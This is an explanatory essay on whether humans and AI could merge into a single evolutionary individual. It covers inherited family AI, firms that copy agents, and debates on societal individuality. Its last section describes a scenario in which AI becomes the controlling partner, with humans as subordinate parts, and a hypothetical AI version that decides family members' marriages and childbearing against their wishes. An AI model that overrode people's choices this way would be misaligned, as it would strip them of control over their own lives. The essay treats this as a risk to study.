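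For AI lineages that reproduce, the problem is how to keep successful combinations of human and AI together. If adults choose their AI systems on an open market, even a perfectly matched person and system are separated when the person dies. Sanctions and partner choice could keep such partnerships beneficial, as they do for soybeans and their bacteria, without producing a merger. A merger with reproducing AI could also require AI that copies itself without supervision, which both sides in the dispute over evolvable AI want to ban.

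A rule that parents pass their AI to their children would make human-AI combinations recur across generations without anyone having to put AI into human eggs or sperm. Rainey's draft suggests that the AI could become necessary for normal development through implants in the nervous system, systems tied to a person's identity, or institutions that provide every child with one. Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, though he thinks independent AI lineages could end up in much the same position if they became reliably attached to human families.

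### Two families over two generations

A hypothetical example shows what inherited AI would need. One family farms in a remote valley and teaches its children to farm there too. Over the years, its AI system has learned to recognise when a sick child needs the long journey to hospital, and the parents raise three children. Another family lives in a city, near a hospital, where its system has learned other things and the parents raise two children. All five children later marry outside the two families, and each couple uses the AI system from the valley or city spouse's family.

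| What the five children receive | Valley grandchildren | City grandchildren | Valley share of grandchildren |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copies of their parents' systems | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| The same new standard system | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The valley family has 60 per cent of the children in either case. If those children inherit the family's system, each of them also raises three, and the family's share rises again. If a company gives everyone the same new system, and valley couples who use it raise only two children each, the share stops rising.

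The two systems therefore have to differ, the difference has to affect how many children survive, and the children's systems have to preserve that difference. A system that made the valley family richer or happier without changing how many of its children survive would have no advantage under natural selection.

So far, selection might be favouring good software rather than a good match between family and software. We can tell which by asking what would happen if the families exchanged systems, as Giger and colleagues did with their fungi and bacteria. Suppose a valley couple would raise three children with the valley system but only one with the city system, while a city couple would raise two with either. If each child were given one of the two systems at random, valley couples would average two children, the same as city couples. So valley life has an advantage only when parents pass on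 both the way of life and the system that suits it.

The combination would be less stable if the valley family's distinctive trait were genetic. A child can receive an exact copy of the whole AI system, but has only a one in two chance of inheriting a gene variant that one parent carries in a single copy, and a grandchild's chance is one in four. Parents can teach a way of life to all their children, so culture may connect people to an inherited AI system more reliably than genes do.

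Selection among families would also be slow, although in 2023 Rainey expected dependence on AI to evolve rapidly once the law was in place. If dependent pairs left 5 per cent more children than others, their share of the population would take about 188 generations, or more than 5,600 years, to rise from 1 to 99 per cent. Even with a 50 per cent advantage, this would take nearly 700 years. People could become dependent much sooner by no longer learning to do what their systems do for them, but this would not require selection among pairs.

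### Why families and AI systems are poorly coupled

AI models change far faster than human generations. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts the median time a model holds the lead at about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 220 times in a 30-year human generation. The actual number could be lower, since a few long leads would raise the average above the median. A family also need not switch models every time the lead changes.

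A family might keep its system's memories and notes and have each new model read them. If every replacement preserved 99 per cent of the difference between two families' systems, 11 per cent would remain after 220 replacements. In the example above, valley children would then raise about 2.1 children each instead of three, and the valley share of grandchildren would be 61 per cent, barely more than with the standard system. With one replacement a year, 74 per cent of the difference would remain after 30 years. Inheritance is possible in principle, but developers would have to make each new model preserve what the old one had learned about the family.

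Horizontal spread is a further difficulty. If 1,000 other households downloaded the valley system, the valley family's nine grandchildren would hold less than 1 per cent of the copies. A version that attracted new customers could then spread even if it led its users to have fewer children. The valley family would also lose its advantage over any neighbours who used the same system. Partnerships that spread this way can still benefit both partners, as many bacterial ones do, but selection would do little to favour particular family lines.

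Developers also have their own interests. A company earns money from its current customers and may gain nothing if their grandchildren thrive. It can also alter the AI in every human-AI pair overnight. Vertical transmission aligns the interests of a symbiont and its host, but it does not align the interests of a third party that can rewrite the symbiont with theirs.

Rainey is particularly worried that governments or cultural and religious groups could interfere by using the rule of inheritance to put the same instructions into every child's system, for example to promote a political cause. Those instructions would spread because of the government's or group's power, whether or not they helped families raise children. Protecting families from this would require limits on outside changes, but a system that nobody could update for 30 years would keep its faults and security weaknesses.

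### Firms that found other firms

Firms could avoid part of the mismatch in speed because they can form and fail within a few years. They vary and compete, but as Rainey notes, they do not normally reproduce in the evolutionary sense. In his 2026 paper, he suggests that AI could change this, an idea not in the earlier draft. He credits Thore Schönfeldt with ideas about how business structures could scaffold such a change.

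In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt explains how this might work. AI agents learn a firm's routines by working with its employees. The firm then copies the agents to a new site, where they provide the structure and knowledge for a second firm, and new employees fill the remaining jobs. The new firm resembles its parent because it has copies of the same agents. Firms that do not earn enough cannot found others, so routines that help firms earn money and found new firms become more common.

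Most organisations do not reproduce regularly because training people and transferring an organisation's structure are expensive. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $1 million a year and needs $10 million to found a copy of itself. After ten years there are two firms. If copyable AI reduced the cost to $1 million, every firm could found another each year, and after ten years there could be 1,024 if the market had room for them all.

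This would give the firm a form of heredity, but its employees would still reproduce independently of it, and their children need not work there. New firms would recruit people from outside, much as each new giant tubeworm takes the bacteria it needs from the sea.

Schönfeldt argues that belonging to a firm could give people fitness advantages they would not have outside it. Membership may raise their income, but in the Swedish families that Goodman and colleagues studied, economic success did not lead to more descendants. Rainey predicts, more modestly, that firms would choose, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. Competition between firms could produce this result without any change in how people reproduce.

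Firms already have ways to limit conflict with their employees. They can reward or dismiss people, and people can leave if they have a better job to go to. Copies of the same agent would have little reason to compete inside a firm. But if every firm rented its agents from the same developer, an update could make the firms more alike and remove much of the variation that selection would act on.

There is no direct evidence yet for lineages of this kind. Schönfeldt describes his results as preliminary, and they come from theoretical analysis, not from observations of firms. His paper builds on Rainey's, which itself draws on Schönfeldt's ideas, so the two papers are not independent support for the proposal.

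### Are human societies already evolutionary individuals?

People already depend on large groups, and biologists disagree about whether this has made societies into evolutionary individuals. Carmel and colleagues introduced a collection of articles on the question in 2023. One article describes the change from hunter-gatherer bands to farming communities as a transition in individuality. Another places the transition more than half a million years ago, when bands joined into tribes with distinct cultures, and regards each closed group together with its culture as the new unit. In the closing article, McShea gives four reasons to think that no such transition has happened, is happening or will happen soon.

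Economic dependence is one argument for a transition. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, by the economist Lisi Krall, compares human grain farming with the fungus farming of ants and termites, and argues that agriculture changed the relation between individual and group so much that a new whole emerged. *Human societal development*, by Yohay Carmel, uses three criteria to examine whether human societies are undergoing a transition: the number of people in a society, how specialised they are, and whether they can live apart from it.

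*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* accepts that societies have become larger and their members more specialised and interdependent. But people have not divided into those who reproduce and those who do not, as bees have. Depending on a society also does not make that society reproduce. City dwellers may be unable to grow food, but that does not make their city produce daughter cities that inherit its characteristics.

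Rainey also denies that human societies reproduce as beehives do. He imagines a government that assigns people to groups, forbids them to move or to have children outside their group, and splits each group that reaches a set target. Successful groups would replace unsuccessful ones. But a new group need not resemble its parent, because both contain a mixture of unrelated people. The rules would also need constant enforcement, since individuals could gain by breaking burdensome ones. Rainey's law on AI devices has the same problem, because parents who could get a better system for their child would have a reason not to pass on their own.

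Other biologists think humans are partway through a major evolutionary transition from individual to group. Stearns (2007) asked whether that transition has stalled. According to Waring and Wood, he thinks selection between groups is weak because migration makes groups more alike genetically and trade makes them more dependent on each other. They also quote Szathmáry's judgement that human groups are too short-lived for a transition "in a purely biological sense".

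Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, argued that culture could remove this obstacle, because groups can keep different languages, laws and customs even while people move and marry between them. In a later preprint, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, they proposed that inheritance is shifting from genes to culture, and that this also shifts selection from individuals to groups. As evidence that groups can succeed in ways that harm their members, they cited early farmers, who were less healthy than their predecessors even though agricultural states later spread across most of the world.

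They suggest two measures of how far the change has gone:

T_P = C/(C + G)

T_ω = B/V

C is the share of the variation in a trait that culture explains, and G is the share that genes explain. V is the total variation in people's fitness, and B is the part that comes from differences between groups. If culture explains 30 per cent of the variation in some behaviour and genes explain 20 per cent, T_P is 0.6. If a quarter of the variation in fitness comes from differences between groups, T_ω is 0.25. A complete transition would bring both measures close to 1.

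These measures could show that people increasingly share their group's fate, but a high T_ω is not enough for selection among groups. If a flood killed most of one town's inhabitants and spared the next town, group membership would explain nearly all the difference in survival. But the towns would not be evolutionary individuals unless they produced new towns that inherited whatever had protected the spared one.

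If Waring and Wood are right, AI could join a transition that culture has already begun. This would fit Bownds's suggestion, drawn from Rainey and Hochberg's article, that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. If their critics are right, thousands of years of dependence on farming, cities and trade have not produced a higher-level individual, so more dependence on AI would not be enough to produce one either. Humans and AI would still need a new way to reproduce as a unit.

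### Who would control the combined individual?

Partners in a merger need not be equal. In complex cells, the nucleus came to control the mitochondrion. In their 2025 article, Rainey and Hochberg imagined AI as the information centre, with humans supplying energy, bodies and reproduction. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes the humans in this scenario as possible subcomponents of a unit that AI coordinates.

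Hochberg did not think this was necessarily threatening. In the release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he said that in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more complex and stable forms of organisation resulted. This is a benefit to the whole, which the parts may not share. For example, most worker bees never reproduce, although they belong to a very successful kind of colony.

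Rainey is more explicit about the danger in the 2026 paper, which adds a warning that was not in his earlier draft. He argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that begins a transition will end up in control. Selection on the combined unit would not favor humans for having made AI, and people could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are.

The valley family shows how this could happen. Suppose a new version of its AI system decides whom family members marry and when they have children, and couples who obey it raise four children instead of three. If one couple uses the new version, another uses the old one, and their children inherit the version their parents used, 16 of the 25 grandchildren, or 64 per cent, will have the new version. Its share will keep growing even if its users would rather make these decisions themselves, because selection depends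 on the number of descendants.

We cannot tell from the comparison with the complex cell which partner would be in control. People resemble the host because they would carry the AI and bear the children, and hosts usually keep control of their symbionts. But AI would handle much of the information, as the nucleus does. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology reports that the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship. Legal control over copying, updates and children's access to other systems would matter more than which partner resembled a nucleus.

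A combined evolutionary individual would not necessarily have a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a human-AI unit would need to count as a cognitive individual. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Hochberg (2026), describe close combinations of people and AI as "tightly-coupled but still distinctive agencies". People in such a unit could still have their own aims, including a wish to leave it, after they had lost control over how it reproduced.
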